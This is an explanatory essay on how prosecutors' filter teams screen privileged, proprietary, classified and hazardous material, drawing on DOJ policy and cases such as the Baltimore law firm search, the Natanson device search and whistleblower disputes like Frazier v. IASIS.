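# Filter Teams and Screening Protocols for Sensitive Material Received from Whistleblowers

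## What is a filter team, and what is it meant to prevent?

A filter team is a group of government staff who work separately from an investigation, read incoming material before the investigators do, and withhold anything the investigators aren't allowed to see. Prosecutors and judges also call it a taint team or a privilege team. US federal prosecutors use these teams mainly when agents have searched somewhere likely to hold lawyers' correspondence, such as a law office or an executive's laptop. A whistleblower, meaning an insider who reports wrongdoing, can create the same problem by sending files to an agency. Some of the files may prove the wrongdoing, while others may contain the company's legal advice or trade secrets, classified information, or technical detail that would help someone cause serious harm. The agency can't be sure which are which until someone reads them.

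Incoming material goes into storage that the investigating team (the agents and lawyers pursuing the case) cannot open. The filter team reviews it and sets aside whatever the investigators have no right to read, sending doubtful items to a judge or another neutral reviewer if the protocol provides for one. The investigating team gets the rest. Federal prosecutors use the definition in *Obtaining Evidence*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for its own lawyers, which describes a team "consisting of agents and lawyers not involved in the underlying investigation". Its members may disclose nothing to the investigating team until the lawyer in charge of the filter team tells them to. Privileged documents go back to the attorney from whom agents took them.

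The department says filter teams protect both privileged confidences and the prosecution itself, which a prosecutor may damage by reading the defense's plans. Lawyers call that damage taint, and Dincher points out in *How to Fix DOJ Privilege Teams* that it can lead a judge to suppress evidence or dismiss the case. A government lawyer still reads the privileged material. The arrangement only separates that lawyer from the people who could use the material against its owner, and it works only as long as the lawyer doesn't tell them what it contains.

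### From law-office searches to a written policy

Filter teams grew out of searches of lawyers' offices. Bloom's *Law Office Search* (1980) discussed these searches at length when they were suddenly emerging as a practice. Podgor and Metcalf's *The Fox Guarding the Henhouse* describes the government repeatedly searching the offices of lawyers who handled drug cases in the 1980s and 1990s. An office search puts many clients' files into government hands at once, and most of those clients are not suspected of anything.

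One early filter arrangement dates from March 1992, when agents searched a law firm in White Plains, New York, for evidence of tax fraud by one of its corporate clients. The tax agent who applied for the warrant promised that agents from outside the case would conduct the search and that a prosecutor with no connection to the case would check the documents before the investigators got them. That prosecutor, who described herself as a "Chinese wall" (a common term then for a barrier between colleagues), held twenty cartons from the firm and told its lawyers that she would pass them on unless somebody went to court. After somebody did, the judge, Brieant (1994), openly doubted in *In re Search Warrant for Law Offices Executed on March 19, 1992* that the public would believe in such a wall.

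The Justice Department wrote the use of filter teams into policy in 1995. *Policy with regard to seeking a search warrant* (Gorelick, 1995), issued by the Deputy Attorney General on October 11, added a section to the prosecutors' manual on searching the premises of an attorney who was a suspect, subject or target of a criminal investigation. It applied to warrants where agents were likely to come across information about clients. The policy now counts phones, email and cloud accounts as premises, and extends to paralegals, consultants and a company's in-house legal advisers. Prosecutors also use filter teams well beyond investigations of lawyers. Gluck (2025), in *Why prosecutorial filter teams aren't allowed under California law*, calls the practice common in federal cases but argues that it has no basis in that state's law.

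### What the privilege covers and where it stops

Filter teams were created to protect attorney-client privilege and work product. A reviewer has to know the limits of both protections as well as the rules. Suppose, for example, that a chemical manufacturer has tested the relief valves on a storage tank and they have failed.

Attorney-client privilege keeps certain communications between lawyer and client out of evidence. Dincher lists four elements. The communication must involve a client or would-be client. It must go to a lawyer, or a lawyer's subordinate, who is acting as a lawyer. It must be confidential and made in the course of seeking legal advice. And the privilege holder, usually the client, must claim the privilege and not have waived it. The privilege covers the communication but not the underlying facts. If the plant manager emails the company's lawyer to ask whether the company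 must legally report the failed test, the email is privileged, but an investigator may still ask the technician what happened or demand the test log.

Most hard cases concern the third element. Company lawyers also give business advice, and someone may ask them in a single email whether a repair is legally necessary and whether it is worth the money. Many courts ask which purpose was primary. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a case on the test for such mixed documents but dismissed it in 2023 without deciding the question. A filter team has to make the same judgment on thousands of documents, often without knowing who the people in them are.

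Work product is material that a party or its lawyer prepares in anticipation of litigation. The Supreme Court recognized protection for it in *Hickman v. Taylor* in 1947, so that one side could not prepare its case by reading the other side's preparation. If the chemical company expects a lawsuit over the valves, and its lawyer interviews the technicians and writes a memo on which of them would make a poor witness, that memo is work product. An opponent can obtain factual information more easily than the lawyer's opinions, which get the strongest protection.

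In the White Plains case, a lawyer at the firm had pulled fourteen cartons of files from the client's records and locked them in his office. He argued that his selection would reveal his thinking. Judge Brieant refused to treat ordinary business records as protected just because a lawyer had sorted them. Where the lawyer had highlighted passages on copies, the judge's solution was to hand over the originals or recopy the pages without the highlighting, so that the evidence could be disclosed without revealing the lawyer's thoughts.

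As Doyle (2007) explained to Congress in *The Thompson Memorandum*, companies often have their lawyers run internal investigations, and much of what those lawyers gather is privileged or work product. This matters for whistleblowers because an internal report on the failed valves is probably the most useful document the company has, and the one an insider would most want to send.

Waiver is the loss of a protection through the holder's own conduct. If the chemical company's chief executive reassures a customer by forwarding the lawyer's advice, the company has probably waived the privilege in that advice. Brieant used the traditional definition, the intentional relinquishment of a known right, and found no waiver when the White Plains client handed subpoenaed papers to the walled-off prosecutor, because the client plainly meant to preserve its claim. The privilege belongs to the company,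 so a technician who copies the lawyer's email and sends it to a regulator is in a different position from the chief executive.

The crime-fraud exception removes attorney-client privilege from communications that further a crime or fraud. If the plant manager asks the lawyer to help word a false test certificate, the request is not privileged, but if the manager has already filed the certificate and now wants a defense, the conversation is privileged even if the manager is guilty. Podgor and Metcalf note that courts disagree on how much proof the exception requires, and that judges often decide whether it applies by reading the documents in private.

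### Three routes into the government's hands

How the government obtains material affects how carefully anyone has sorted it beforehand. In a seizure, agents with a search warrant take the material without warning. This prevents people from destroying evidence, but the owner can't first set aside letters from lawyers, and agents who take a computer take everything on it. In compelled production, the government serves a subpoena, a legal demand for specified documents. The recipient can search its own files, withhold what it considers privileged, and ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand before the government sees any of the documents. The Justice Department tells its prosecutors to consider a subpoena or another source before searching a lawyer's premises, unless that would put the evidence or the investigation at risk.

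In a recent dispute, the government used both routes, a search and a subpoena. On January 14, 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, for evidence against a government contractor whom they suspected of passing her classified documents. They took two laptops, a phone, a portable drive, a recorder and an exercise watch. At about the same time, the government subpoenaed the newspaper for substantially the same information. The newspaper offered to answer the subpoena if it got the devices back. The government refused, although it later acknowledged that it had grounds to obtain only a small fraction of what it had seized. The magistrate judge set out this history in the February ruling, *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026).

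Voluntary disclosure by an insider differs from both. No judge has approved a warrant, and the company may not know about the disclosure, in which case it cannot object. The insider chooses the files and knows which ones matter, so there may well be less irrelevant material than in a seizure. But the insider is usually not a lawyer, may be frightened or in a hurry, and has good reason to send too much rather than too little.

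### Four kinds of sensitive material

Such a folder can also contain sensitive material that isn't privileged. Suppose the technician at the chemical company sends a regulator everything on the shared drive about the storage tank. Along with the lawyer's email, the regulator receives drawings of a valve that competitors would pay to see, a calculation of which failures would release the tank's contents over the nearby town, and, because the company supplies the military, a defense contract annex marked Top Secret.

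The harm with the lawyer's email is unfair use against the holder, because the government would be building its case from the company's own request for advice. The valve drawings are proprietary content, meaning trade secrets and other confidential business information, and the harm is loss of commercial value. That loss would come mainly from the drawings reaching a rival, through a leak, a public court filing or an official who later changes jobs, rather than from an investigator reading them.

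Classified information starts to cause harm when it reaches someone the government has not cleared to have it. Information is labeled Top Secret if its unauthorized release "could reasonably be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage to the national security". Further markings can narrow the audience, for instance to US nationals only. The release calculation is hazardous content, which is information that could itself help someone cause serious harm, regardless of who owns it. The danger is that a person willing to do damage gets a copy, even if the government never classified the calculation and the company never treated it as secret.

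A screen that deals with one of these harms can leave another untouched or make it worse, as the dispute over the Natanson devices shows. Besides whatever the contractor had sent her, the devices held correspondence with lawyers and her doctor, and she had built up nearly 1,200 confidential sources. The government proposed a filter team that included experts in recognizing national security information. The magistrate judge decided to review the devices himself, and the government objected that a judge would miss things. It argued that the contractor had disguised the classified origin of some documents, and that if Natanson had emailed her editor about an unnamed source and pasted in a few lines from that source, a judge would see an ordinary newsroom email and return it to her.

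A district judge rejected the objection in May, in a second ruling with the same title, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). The judge reasoned that the government and the newspaper could both help the magistrate judge find the right documents, and that the government could supply search terms in confidence. That may be enough when the reviewer is looking for one contractor's material, but in general, someone who is good at spotting a lawyer's letter has no special skill at spotting a disguised secret. In this case, the people with that skill worked for a government that was trying to find leakers.

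The remedies for privileged and classified material also differ. Returning a privileged letter to its owner mostly cures the harm, which is why the Justice Department's policy calls for it. But returning a classified file to an uncleared owner repeats the harm, so the magistrate judge would not order the return of all of Natanson's devices. Exceptions to privilege don't resolve the other risks either. If the lawyer's email about the valves falls under the crime-fraud exception, investigators may read it, but a release calculation attached to it is still just as dangerous.

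Hazardous content fits the filter-team model worst. The model restricts who reads a document but allows a good deal of copying. Reviewers load files into a database, contractors maintain the database, and several people look at the doubtful items. This is harmless for a privileged letter as long as none of those people talks to the investigators, but every copy of the release calculation is another that somebody could steal, including from the filter team's own server.

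Privileged and classified material also differ in what can be retold. An investigator who cannot have the lawyer's email can still be told that the valves failed on a certain date, because the privilege never covered that fact. In a classified annex, the fact itself may be secret, in which case paraphrasing it does the same damage as disclosing the page.

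## How does a prosecutors' filter team work, and who makes the final decision?

When the government and a privilege holder disagree about a document, a judge decides. It is less clear who decides about documents nobody has disputed, which make up most of any large seizure. A filter attorney who mistakes a privileged letter for ordinary business mail may pass it to the investigators before the privilege holder knows anyone has read it. Protocols differ mainly in how they guard against that mistake.

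The Justice Department leaves much of the design to its local offices. Under section 9-13.420 of its manual, which covers searches of lawyers' premises, prosecutors decide before seeking a warrant whether a filter team, a judge, or a special master (a neutral person appointed by a court) will do the review. They also decide whether the judge or special master will see every document or only the arguable ones, and whether the searched lawyer will get copies. The department encourages providing copies unless doing so would interfere with the investigation.

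### The steps in one district

*Office Policy on Implementation and Use of Filter Teams* (Duncan, 2018) sets out the details for the Eastern District of Kentucky, where Duncan was the chief federal prosecutor. The policy applies in civil and criminal cases and covers documents that arrive from an informant or in an unsolicited message, as well as those that agents seize.

Suppose agents have searched the chemical company with the failed valves and copied its email server. As soon as the prosecutor sees a reasonable possibility that the copy includes privileged messages, the prosecutor must stop reading and tell the agents to stop. The prosecutor must also ask a senior colleague to decide whether the case needs a filter attorney. If it does, the prosecutor writes a memo describing the investigation and instructing the filter team, and the investigating agency supplies a filter agent.

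Every branch office and litigating division in the district has at least one designated filter attorney, who is trained in privilege and serves for a year. The filter attorney must come from a different branch or division than the prosecutors on the case, although both may work in the Lexington office. A technical specialist loads the files into a review database and takes no part in the prosecutors' other work on the case. After that, the prosecutors can tell the filter team everything about the investigation, but the filter team can tell them only how far the review has progressed.

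To find the privileged messages, the filter attorney asks the company's lawyer for search terms and for the names, email addresses and phone numbers of the legal team. Without that list, a reviewer could easily mistake an outside lawyer's note for a supplier's. The filter attorney can skip this step if contacting the lawyer would damage the investigation. Similarly, prosecutors who want recorded jail calls must make sure that the jail knows who the prisoner's lawyers are and has removed the calls with them.

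The filter attorney sorts the documents into privileged, not privileged and potentially privileged, and treats anything doubtful as potentially privileged. A log lists each document's number, date, sender, recipient, subject and classification, and any privilege that may apply.

Next, the filter attorney sends the company's lawyer the documents that look unprivileged, before the investigators see them. This outside check guards against the more damaging mistake, because wrongly releasing a document lets the investigators read the company's legal advice, while wrongly withholding one deprives them of a piece of evidence. The company's lawyer gets a reasonable time to object. If the filter attorney disagrees with an objection, the document goes to a judge under seal.

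The check is weaker in a covert investigation, because the filter attorney can't contact the company's lawyer without revealing the investigation. Duncan told filter teams to follow the same steps but postpone contacting the lawyer. Meanwhile, they must resolve doubts in the target's favor, take documents to a judge if necessary, and keep especially careful records. Even so, the investigators may get documents that only government employees have checked.

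After the review, the filter agent marks and secures the privileged originals, and the team removes the privileged files from the evidence that prosecutors can open. Duncan required secure storage but did not address returning or destroying the files.

The company can't enforce the policy, because Duncan added a disclaimer that it creates no legal rights. The pressure to follow it comes from judges, who can throw out evidence and remove tainted prosecutors from a case. The department's professional responsibility office, whose advice Duncan quotes, therefore tells filter teams that they must both block privileged material and be able to prove to a court that they did. It suggests asking a court to approve the procedure in advance.

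### The Baltimore law firm

Six months later, prosecutors in Maryland did get a court's approval in advance, but an appeals court later rejected their procedure. They were investigating a lawyer whom they suspected of helping drug dealers launder money and obstruct federal investigations. They came to suspect that the lawyer's own defense attorney, a partner at a Baltimore firm, was obstructing them too. On June 13, 2019, a magistrate judge, a federal judge who handles warrants and other preliminary matters, approved a search of the firm and the prosecutors' proposed filter protocol without the firm's knowledge. Five days later, fifteen tax and drug agents spent six hours in the firm's offices and copied the partner's entire email account.

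*United States v. Under Seal* (King, 2019), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which includes Maryland and Virginia, concerned a law firm partner's emails. Of about 37,000 emails in the partner's inbox, 62 came from the client under investigation or contained the client's surname. Of about 15,000 in the sent folder, 54 had a similar connection. These 116 emails were about 0.2 percent of the total. Many of the others concerned the firm's other clients, some of whom the same US Attorney's office was investigating or prosecuting for unrelated crimes.

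The filter team consisted of prosecutors and support staff from that office's Greenbelt branch, along with tax agents, drug agents and forensic examiners. The investigating team's lawyers worked in the Baltimore branch. If the filter team thought it could release a privileged document with redactions, or that an exception such as crime-fraud might apply, it had to show the document to the partner's lawyer and take any disagreement to the court. But it could send documents it judged unprivileged to the investigators without asking the firm or a judge, whereas in Kentucky defense counsel gets to see those documents first.

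The firm asked a district judge to stop the review, and he refused. He thought that filter teams could be neutral, that prosecutors rarely broke their ethical duties, and that the firm had not shown irreparable harm. After the firm appealed, the judge amended the protocol, with both sides' agreement, so that nothing could go to the investigators without the firm's consent or a court order. The appeals court halted the review anyway and later assigned all of it to the magistrate judge.

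King's main objection was that deciding whether a document is privileged is a judge's job, which the Constitution doesn't let a court delegate to the executive branch, especially when the executive has a stake in the answer. The protocol even let agents and paralegals mark documents as unprivileged. King also thought the magistrate judge had acted too early, because she approved the protocol before anyone knew what the agents would seize and after hearing only from the government. She might well have rejected it if she had known that 99.8 percent of the emails had no visible link to the client.

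The filter team could also ask the firm's clients directly to waive their privilege. Professional rules generally forbid lawyers from contacting another lawyer's client about the matter at hand. The prosecutors had asked the firm for a list of its clients, saying they wanted to make sure nobody on the filter team was working on those clients' cases. The firm declined, and King pointed out that the team could have used the list to seek waivers.

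The two courts considered different kinds of harm. The district judge asked whether privileged information was likely to get past the filter team. King held that the firm's clients were harmed as soon as the filter team read their mail, and that nobody could undo that harm. He doubted that the public would believe a prosecutor could read about another client's crimes and forget them. The agents on the team also had supervisors who might want to hear about such crimes, and the government had never promised not to use what it came across.

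It is unclear how far the ruling reaches. Judge Rushing, who agreed with the result, described the facts as unique and noted that the majority had not said the amended protocol let the filter team do a judge's work. On that reading, a filter team may be acceptable if it can't release anything on its own authority. King's view of the harm suggests a stricter rule, because the team would still have read everything under the amended protocol.

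### Other appeals courts

The federal appeals courts, each of which sets the law for its own region, have not settled what harm a filter team is supposed to prevent. If the only harm is that investigators might use privileged material, a reliable barrier between them and the filter team is enough. But if the privilege holder is harmed when any government lawyer reads the material, the barrier can't prevent that harm, because the filter team's lawyers have already read it.

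*In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, a 2006 Sixth Circuit decision, refused to let a government filter team be the first to review documents subpoenaed by a grand jury, some of which others claimed were privileged. Judge Boggs wrote the opinion, which King relied on heavily thirteen years later. Boggs reasoned that filter attorneys have an interest in the investigation as well as in protecting privilege, and he compared the arrangement to leaving a fox in charge of a henhouse. He expected that some filter attorneys would make mistakes or break the rules. Even an honest prosecutor, he reasoned, may take a narrower view of privilege than the holder does, so honest errors will tend to favor the government. Boggs cited the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, in which a filter team had let tapes of Noriega's conversations with lawyers through to the investigators.

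The Sixth Circuit wanted the people claiming privilege to do the privilege review, which was easy to arrange because the government did not yet have the documents. The court accepted that filter teams make more sense after a search, when the government already has the material and someone has to sort it.

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, has accepted a protocol that lets privilege holders review documents first even after a search. In the 2021 case *Korf*, agents had searched the offices of a group of companies, including an in-house lawyer's office. The magistrate judge changed the government's protocol so that the companies reviewed the documents first and listed those they considered privileged. The filter team could challenge the list, but investigators could get a listed document only if the companies agreed or a court ordered it. The companies still objected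 to any government lawyer seeing the listed documents, but the appeals court thought this objection was unlikely to succeed. It distinguished the Baltimore case, where the government's team had reviewed the documents first.

In *Harbor Healthcare System v. United States*, also from 2021, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered whether the government could keep privileged files after screening them. Agents had searched a health-care company and taken the files of its compliance director, who often corresponded with its lawyers. A filter team screened the files, but the government kept the privileged ones. When the company asked for them back, the trial judge reasoned that it could wait and ask a court to suppress the evidence if the government ever brought charges. The Fifth Circuit disagreed because the government was harming the company by holding its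 confidential communications, and suppressing evidence at a later trial would not repair that harm. On that reasoning, locking the privileged files in a cabinet after screening, as Duncan's policy allows, is not enough. Judge Andrew Oldham of the same court voiced doubts about filter teams again in *United States v. Fluitt* in 2024.

Other rulings restrict who may review the documents. The Third Circuit ruled in 2015 that agents who aren't lawyers may not decide what is privileged. It also confirmed that a judge can always insist on a special master or read the documents personally. In a 2007 case about the search of a congressional office, where the Constitution protects legislative papers, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the member of Congress must have a chance to claim the privilege before the executive branch sees the papers.

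A procedure like Kentucky's, in which the defense sees every document before release, addresses the complaint that nobody catches the filter team's mistakes, but not the complaint that government lawyers are reading other people's legal advice.

### The government's case

After a search, the government already has the documents, and someone has to sort them. Prosecutors argue that they are the best people to do it, and some of their reasons are good.

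One argument for filter teams is that the obvious alternatives can wreck an investigation. In Baltimore, a partner at the firm asked the agents to copy only emails containing the client's name or other relevant search terms. The government refused because it could not sort the account on the spot, and because a lawyer it suspected of obstruction would have learned from the search terms what it was looking for. Search terms can also miss evidence, since someone hiding a crime may never use a client's real name in an email. Letting the holder of the material review it first raises the same problem, because the holder may be the suspect. A suspect has reason to claim privilege over too much material and to work slowly, and will learn from the review what evidence the government has.

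Filter teams are also fast. The agents searched the Baltimore firm on June 18, and when the appeals court stopped the review on July 17, the team had substantially finished reading and coding everything. A magistrate judge with a full calendar and a couple of clerks could hardly work that quickly. Using a filter team also means that neither the government nor the defendant has to pay an outside reviewer.

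The investigating team can also brief the filter team in full, so its members know who the people in the emails are and can recognize a request for help with a fraud. Agents can contribute what they know about tax records or classified programs. In a covert investigation, the government can keep the group small, and its members have already accepted a duty of secrecy. Even a filter attorney who wants a conviction has reason not to leak privileged material to colleagues, because a leak may destroy their case and expose the attorney to professional discipline.

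King was not persuaded by the complaint about delay, because the government had chosen a search over a subpoena and should have expected a dispute over the filter team. He also did not accept that the team needed to read unrelated emails for context, which in his view amounted to seizing documents without probable cause. On professional incentives, he cited *United States v. Elbaz*, another Maryland case, in which a filter team had let thousands of potentially privileged documents reach the prosecutors.

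But King did not really answer the argument about tipping off a suspect. His preferred procedure, a hearing with both sides after the search, works only because a physical search is no longer secret once agents arrive. A wiretap or a secret copy of an email account stays secret, so no hearing with both sides is possible until the government is ready to reveal it.

### The search of a reporter's devices

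The dispute over Hannah Natanson's devices tested the argument from expertise because the government was looking for classified information. According to *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026), by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the government had never before searched a reporter's home in a national security leak investigation. The committee, which gives journalists legal help, supported Natanson in court.

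Magistrate Judge William Porter turned down the government's first two applications because he thought it was trying to identify Natanson's confidential sources. After hours of discussion, he approved a warrant limited to records from October 1, 2025 onward that came from or related to the contractor, Aurelio Perez-Lugones. A week after the search, he ordered the government to preserve the devices but not look at what was on them. Natanson told the court that her sources had gone silent since the search, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises* (2026).

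On February 24, 2026, Porter rejected the government's filter team and ruled that the court would identify the material covered by the warrant and return the rest. The Associated Press' *Judge bars government from wholesale search of Washington Post reporter's seized devices* (2026) quotes him as forbidding an "unsupervised, wholesale search". He relied on the Baltimore ruling and adapted its image, comparing the government's filter team to a fox in charge of the *Washington Post*'s henhouse. He had also lost some trust in the prosecutors because their warrant application had not mentioned the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which restricts searches for journalists' working material. Porter thought he might have refused the warrant if they had mentioned it.

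The government objected on March 10. Anthony Trenga, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, upheld Porter's decision on May 4. He relied mainly on Natanson's position as a reporter, and her side had not argued that her correspondence with lawyers would have been enough on its own. Before the government may override a reporter's confidentiality, the Fourth Circuit considers whether the information is relevant, whether the government can get it another way, and whether the need is compelling. Trenga thought perhaps a handful of documents were relevant and more than a thousand were not. A judge could pick out the relevant ones, so the government had no compelling need to read the others.

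The government argued that the 1980 law did not protect the devices because the law excludes contraband and the classified documents were contraband. But the government conceded that the devices almost certainly held protected material too. Trenga replied that the law would mean nothing if one classified document could remove protection from everything stored with it.

A filter team would have been a poor remedy in Natanson's case even if its members had told the investigators nothing. Her sources were federal employees who feared retaliation from the government, and filter attorneys work for the government. The Justice Department's rules on searching journalists list filter teams among the required safeguards, but a filter team protects a source only if the source has nothing to fear from its members.

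The government argued that a judge would miss classified lines pasted into an ordinary email. It said only an "original classification authority", an official with the power to classify information, could reliably recognize such lines as secret. Porter planned to do the review without these officials.

Trenga answered that Porter could expect help and confidential search terms, and that Porter was looking for documents on particular subjects, which he was well able to identify. Some of these documents, such as the published articles and the messages between Natanson and the contractor, were probably not classified. Porter had already ordered the government to propose a review procedure, and the government could say so if it thought the resulting review would miss documents.

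This answers part of the objection. A search term taken from a secret report will find a copied sentence but may miss a paraphrase. Trenga did not have the search procedure before him when he ruled, and Porter had not yet begun the review. The ruling therefore settles who should do the review but contains no evidence about how well a judge would do it.

The government also cited a 1979 Supreme Court case to argue that a judge who searches the devices becomes a member of the search party and takes over the executive's work. Trenga saw no such problem, because Porter had played no part in the search or in choosing what to seize. Finally, the government claimed that a court would struggle to find a suitable place and technology for the review, and that secrets might leak. Trenga responded that courts often review large amounts of classified material, and said he could not see why the technical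 problems would be easier for the government.

On November 10, the Fourth Circuit ruled again on journalists' records, this time in a separate leak investigation. A district judge had ordered LinkedIn to disclose a broad range of user records for a group of journalists. Kunzelman (2026) reports in *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* that the order covered eighteen months in which the journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories, and that it would have exposed every confidential source they had contacted on the site. The appeals court unanimously told the judge to narrow the order but refused to cancel it. The ruling was not about filter teams, but a narrower order leaves fewer innocent people's records for anyone to read, and most of the trouble in the Baltimore and Natanson cases came from how much agents had taken.

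### Comparing the reviewers

The government usually staffs a filter team with either prosecutors borrowed for one case or a standing unit dedicated to filter work. The Justice Department's Fraud Section, which prosecutes financial and health-care fraud across the country, set up a standing unit called the Special Matters Unit in 2020. Its lawyers screen evidence for privilege, argue privilege disputes in court, and train other prosecutors. A special master or a judge can also do the screening, which moves it outside the executive branch.

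| Reviewer | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prosecutors | Low: they often share an office with the investigators | Good on privilege; easy to brief on the case | Fast if nobody objects | Staff time |
| Standing unit | Somewhat better, but still part of the prosecution service | Very good on privilege, through constant practice | Fast if nobody objects | Permanent staff |
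| Special master | High | Depends on the person; can hire help | Slow to start, then steady | Fees, which may be large |
| Judge | Highest | Good on law; needs help with technical or classified subjects | Slow for large seizures | No fee, but scarce court time |

A standing unit would have solved some of the problems in Baltimore. Its lawyers are less likely than a local prosecutor to be handling cases against the searched firm's other clients. They also see many more emails that mix legal and business advice than someone serving a one-year turn in Kentucky. But they work for the same section as the prosecutors whose evidence they screen, and King's constitutional objection applies equally to them.

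Judges have used special masters mostly for searches of lawyers' offices. After agents searched the office of Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's lawyer, in April 2018, a judge in New York heard both sides within four days. Two weeks later she appointed a special master, the retired judge Barbara Jones, who had largely finished by August. King presented this as the sensible way to proceed, partly because the filter team had read nothing while the judge was deciding. The expense of a special master matters more to a small business or an individual than it did in that case, particularly if the court makes the owner of the documents pay a share. Classified material would further limit who could serve, since special masters need a security clearance, as do judges' staff, though federal judges themselves don't.

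The speed of the two reviews is hard to compare. The filter team in Baltimore finished its review in a month, while Porter had not begun his when Trenga ruled, 110 days after agents searched Natanson's home, but nearly all of that time was spent arguing over who should do the review. The Baltimore team's work also saved very little time, because the appeals court made the magistrate judge do the review again. A filter team is the fastest option only when the holder accepts it, so prosecutors who start by offering the holder notice and a first look at the material may well get their evidence sooner than those who don't.

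The four reviewers can also share the work, roughly as they did in *Korf*. The holder's lawyers list what they consider privileged, government filter attorneys challenge the doubtful claims, and a judge reads only what remains in dispute. This reduces the judge's work and limits what government lawyers see. But the holder must know that the government has the documents and be able to assert privilege, and an agency that received them in confidence from an insider may have good reason not to tell the holder.

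## What changes when a whistleblower hands over the documents?

When the technician at the chemical company emails a folder to a regulator, no warrant limits what is in it, and the company may never find out. Protecting the company's legal advice is then up to the technician and the regulator.

A Delaware lawsuit shows how much an insider can hand over unnoticed. In September 2018, Russell Rogers sued his employer, the payment-card company InComm, under the state's version of the federal False Claims Act. These laws let a private person, called a relator, sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of any money recovered. InComm fired Rogers in October for reasons unrelated to the lawsuit and asked for its laptop back. Before he returned it, one of his law firms copied the entire drive, which held 36,648 files.

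According to Judge Paul Wallace's opinion in the Delaware Superior Court case *State of Delaware ex rel. Rogers v. The Bancorp Bank* (2023), the firm then opened 874 of the files and gave 108 to the state. InComm had its laptop back and suspected nothing until June 2020, when Rogers disclosed the copy in answer to a written question. The state, which had joined the lawsuit in May 2019, did not learn of the copy until September 2020.

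False claims laws require relators to give the government substantially all the material evidence they have, which encourages them to send too much. A relator who has a privileged memo may break that rule by withholding it or a different rule by including it.

The Constitution places few limits on what an agency may accept from a whistleblower. Its ban on unreasonable searches applies only to the government, and in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) the Supreme Court let prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen. But the government must be a passive recipient. If an official asks the whistleblower to copy the rest of a shared drive, the whistleblower may become the government's agent and the copying a warrantless search.

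*Burdeau* doesn't remove anyone's privilege. An agency may lawfully receive the lawyer's email about the valves and still be unable to use it, because the technician can't waive the company's privilege.

Even a chief executive loses the power to waive a company's privilege on leaving office. Peter Klune ran a public hospital district in Blythe, California. In November 2012, he and a lawyer the hospital had hired to investigate suspected kickbacks gave the district attorney the lawyer's memo on the subject. The hospital ended Klune's contract two months later, and he kept a drive of documents in case he had to prove that he had not taken part in any kickbacks.

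When Klune and two other executives sued, the hospital demanded the documents back. In *Rutherford v. Palo Verde Health Care District* (2014), a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the Central District of California held that the privilege belonged to the hospital, which had lost it for some of the documents. Klune could still show his own lawyers the documents that were still privileged, for use in the lawsuit, as long as they all kept them confidential. The patient records on the drive had to be returned so that the hospital could remove the patients' details.

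If a whistleblower consults a lawyer first, the lawyer can sort the files before an agency sees them. But then the first person to screen the files is someone who wants the whistleblower to win the case.

### Whether to tell the company

Judges have been most comfortable with screening when the privilege holder takes part, as the companies' lawyers did in *Korf*. An agency that has received a folder from an insider can get that help only by revealing that it has the folder. If five people can open the shared drive, and one of them complained about the valves last month, the company can work out who the whistleblower is.

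One answer is to delay telling the company that the whistleblower's lawyers have its privileged documents. The False Claims Act already does this, because a relator files the complaint under seal while the government decides whether to join. In *Frazier v. IASIS* (2012), a federal judge in Arizona held that a relator's lawyers need not give that notice until the court unseals the complaint. Wallace took the same view in Delaware.

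Notice to the company can be delayed for years. Jerre Frazier sued the hospital company IASIS Healthcare in March 2005, and the court unsealed the case in August 2007, according to Health Imaging's *Whistleblower suit against Iasis dismissed*. If investigators read a lawyer's letter in the first month, an objection two years later comes too late to stop them learning from it. Delayed notice protects the company only if the doubtful files stay in quarantine (unopened, on an isolated system) until the company can object, so the agency can't use them in the meantime. When an insider sends a tip without filing a lawsuit, there is no case to unseal, so the agency has to decide when to notify the company and can usually find a reason to wait.

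The agency could also give the company notice without revealing where it got the documents, by subpoenaing the same records. The company would then search its own files and list the documents it was withholding as privileged, and filter staff could compare that list with the insider's documents. A company can be under investigation for a long time without learning that a relator exists. IASIS, for example, received a subpoena from a federal inspector general in September 2005, while Frazier's suit was still sealed.

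Subpoenaing the company for the same documents works best when many people could have complained, or when the company already expects an inquiry. Otherwise the subpoena may prompt someone to destroy evidence, and a request that matches the whistleblower's folder too closely will point to the whistleblower. The agency also has to keep the folder away from whoever drafts the subpoena. If the drafter has read the lawyer's email, the company can later argue that the government learned what to ask for from the company's legal advice.

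The agency could also ask a neutral reviewer without involving the company. Wallace thought that Rogers's lawyer should have taken his doubts to the judge while the case was sealed, and quoted an earlier court's advice: "when in doubt, ask the court". The judge can read the documents privately without exposing anybody.

But a reviewer who hears from only one side lacks some of the information needed to judge privilege. Even with arguments from both sides, the judge in Klune's case could not tell from the hospital's heavily redacted samples whether their privilege labels were accurate. After reading the documents in full, the judge found that two sets the hospital had claimed as privileged were not privileged at all. A reviewer with only the insider's folder may not know that a name on the copy line belongs to an outside lawyer. Normally the party claiming a privilege has to prove it, but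 an absent company can't, so the reviewer would have to presume privilege in doubtful cases and withhold some usable evidence. An agency acting on a tip also has no sealed lawsuit and may have no judge to ask.

### Who pays when the documents are privileged

The relator's lawyers often bear the penalty. Frazier was the compliance officer at IASIS, which said he took about 1,300 pages when he left. An alert on JD Supra, a site for law firms' commentary, quotes the judge's conclusion that Frazier stole documents and used them against IASIS. His lawyers noticed that some of the documents looked privileged and put those in a sealed box. They said they had not read them or relied on them in the complaint.

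Judge Robert Clive Jones found that this was not enough, and that Frazier's lawyers should have asked the court what to do with the box and told IASIS about it once the case was unsealed. Ropes & Gray (2012), the firm that represented IASIS, reports that Jones thought they had "feigned ignorance" when the company asked for its documents. After more than four years of argument over the documents, he disqualified the lawyers and ordered them to pay some of the company's costs. But he cited the box in declining to find extraordinary bad faith. Frazier had already settled and dropped his appeal, so these sanctions applied only to the lawyers.

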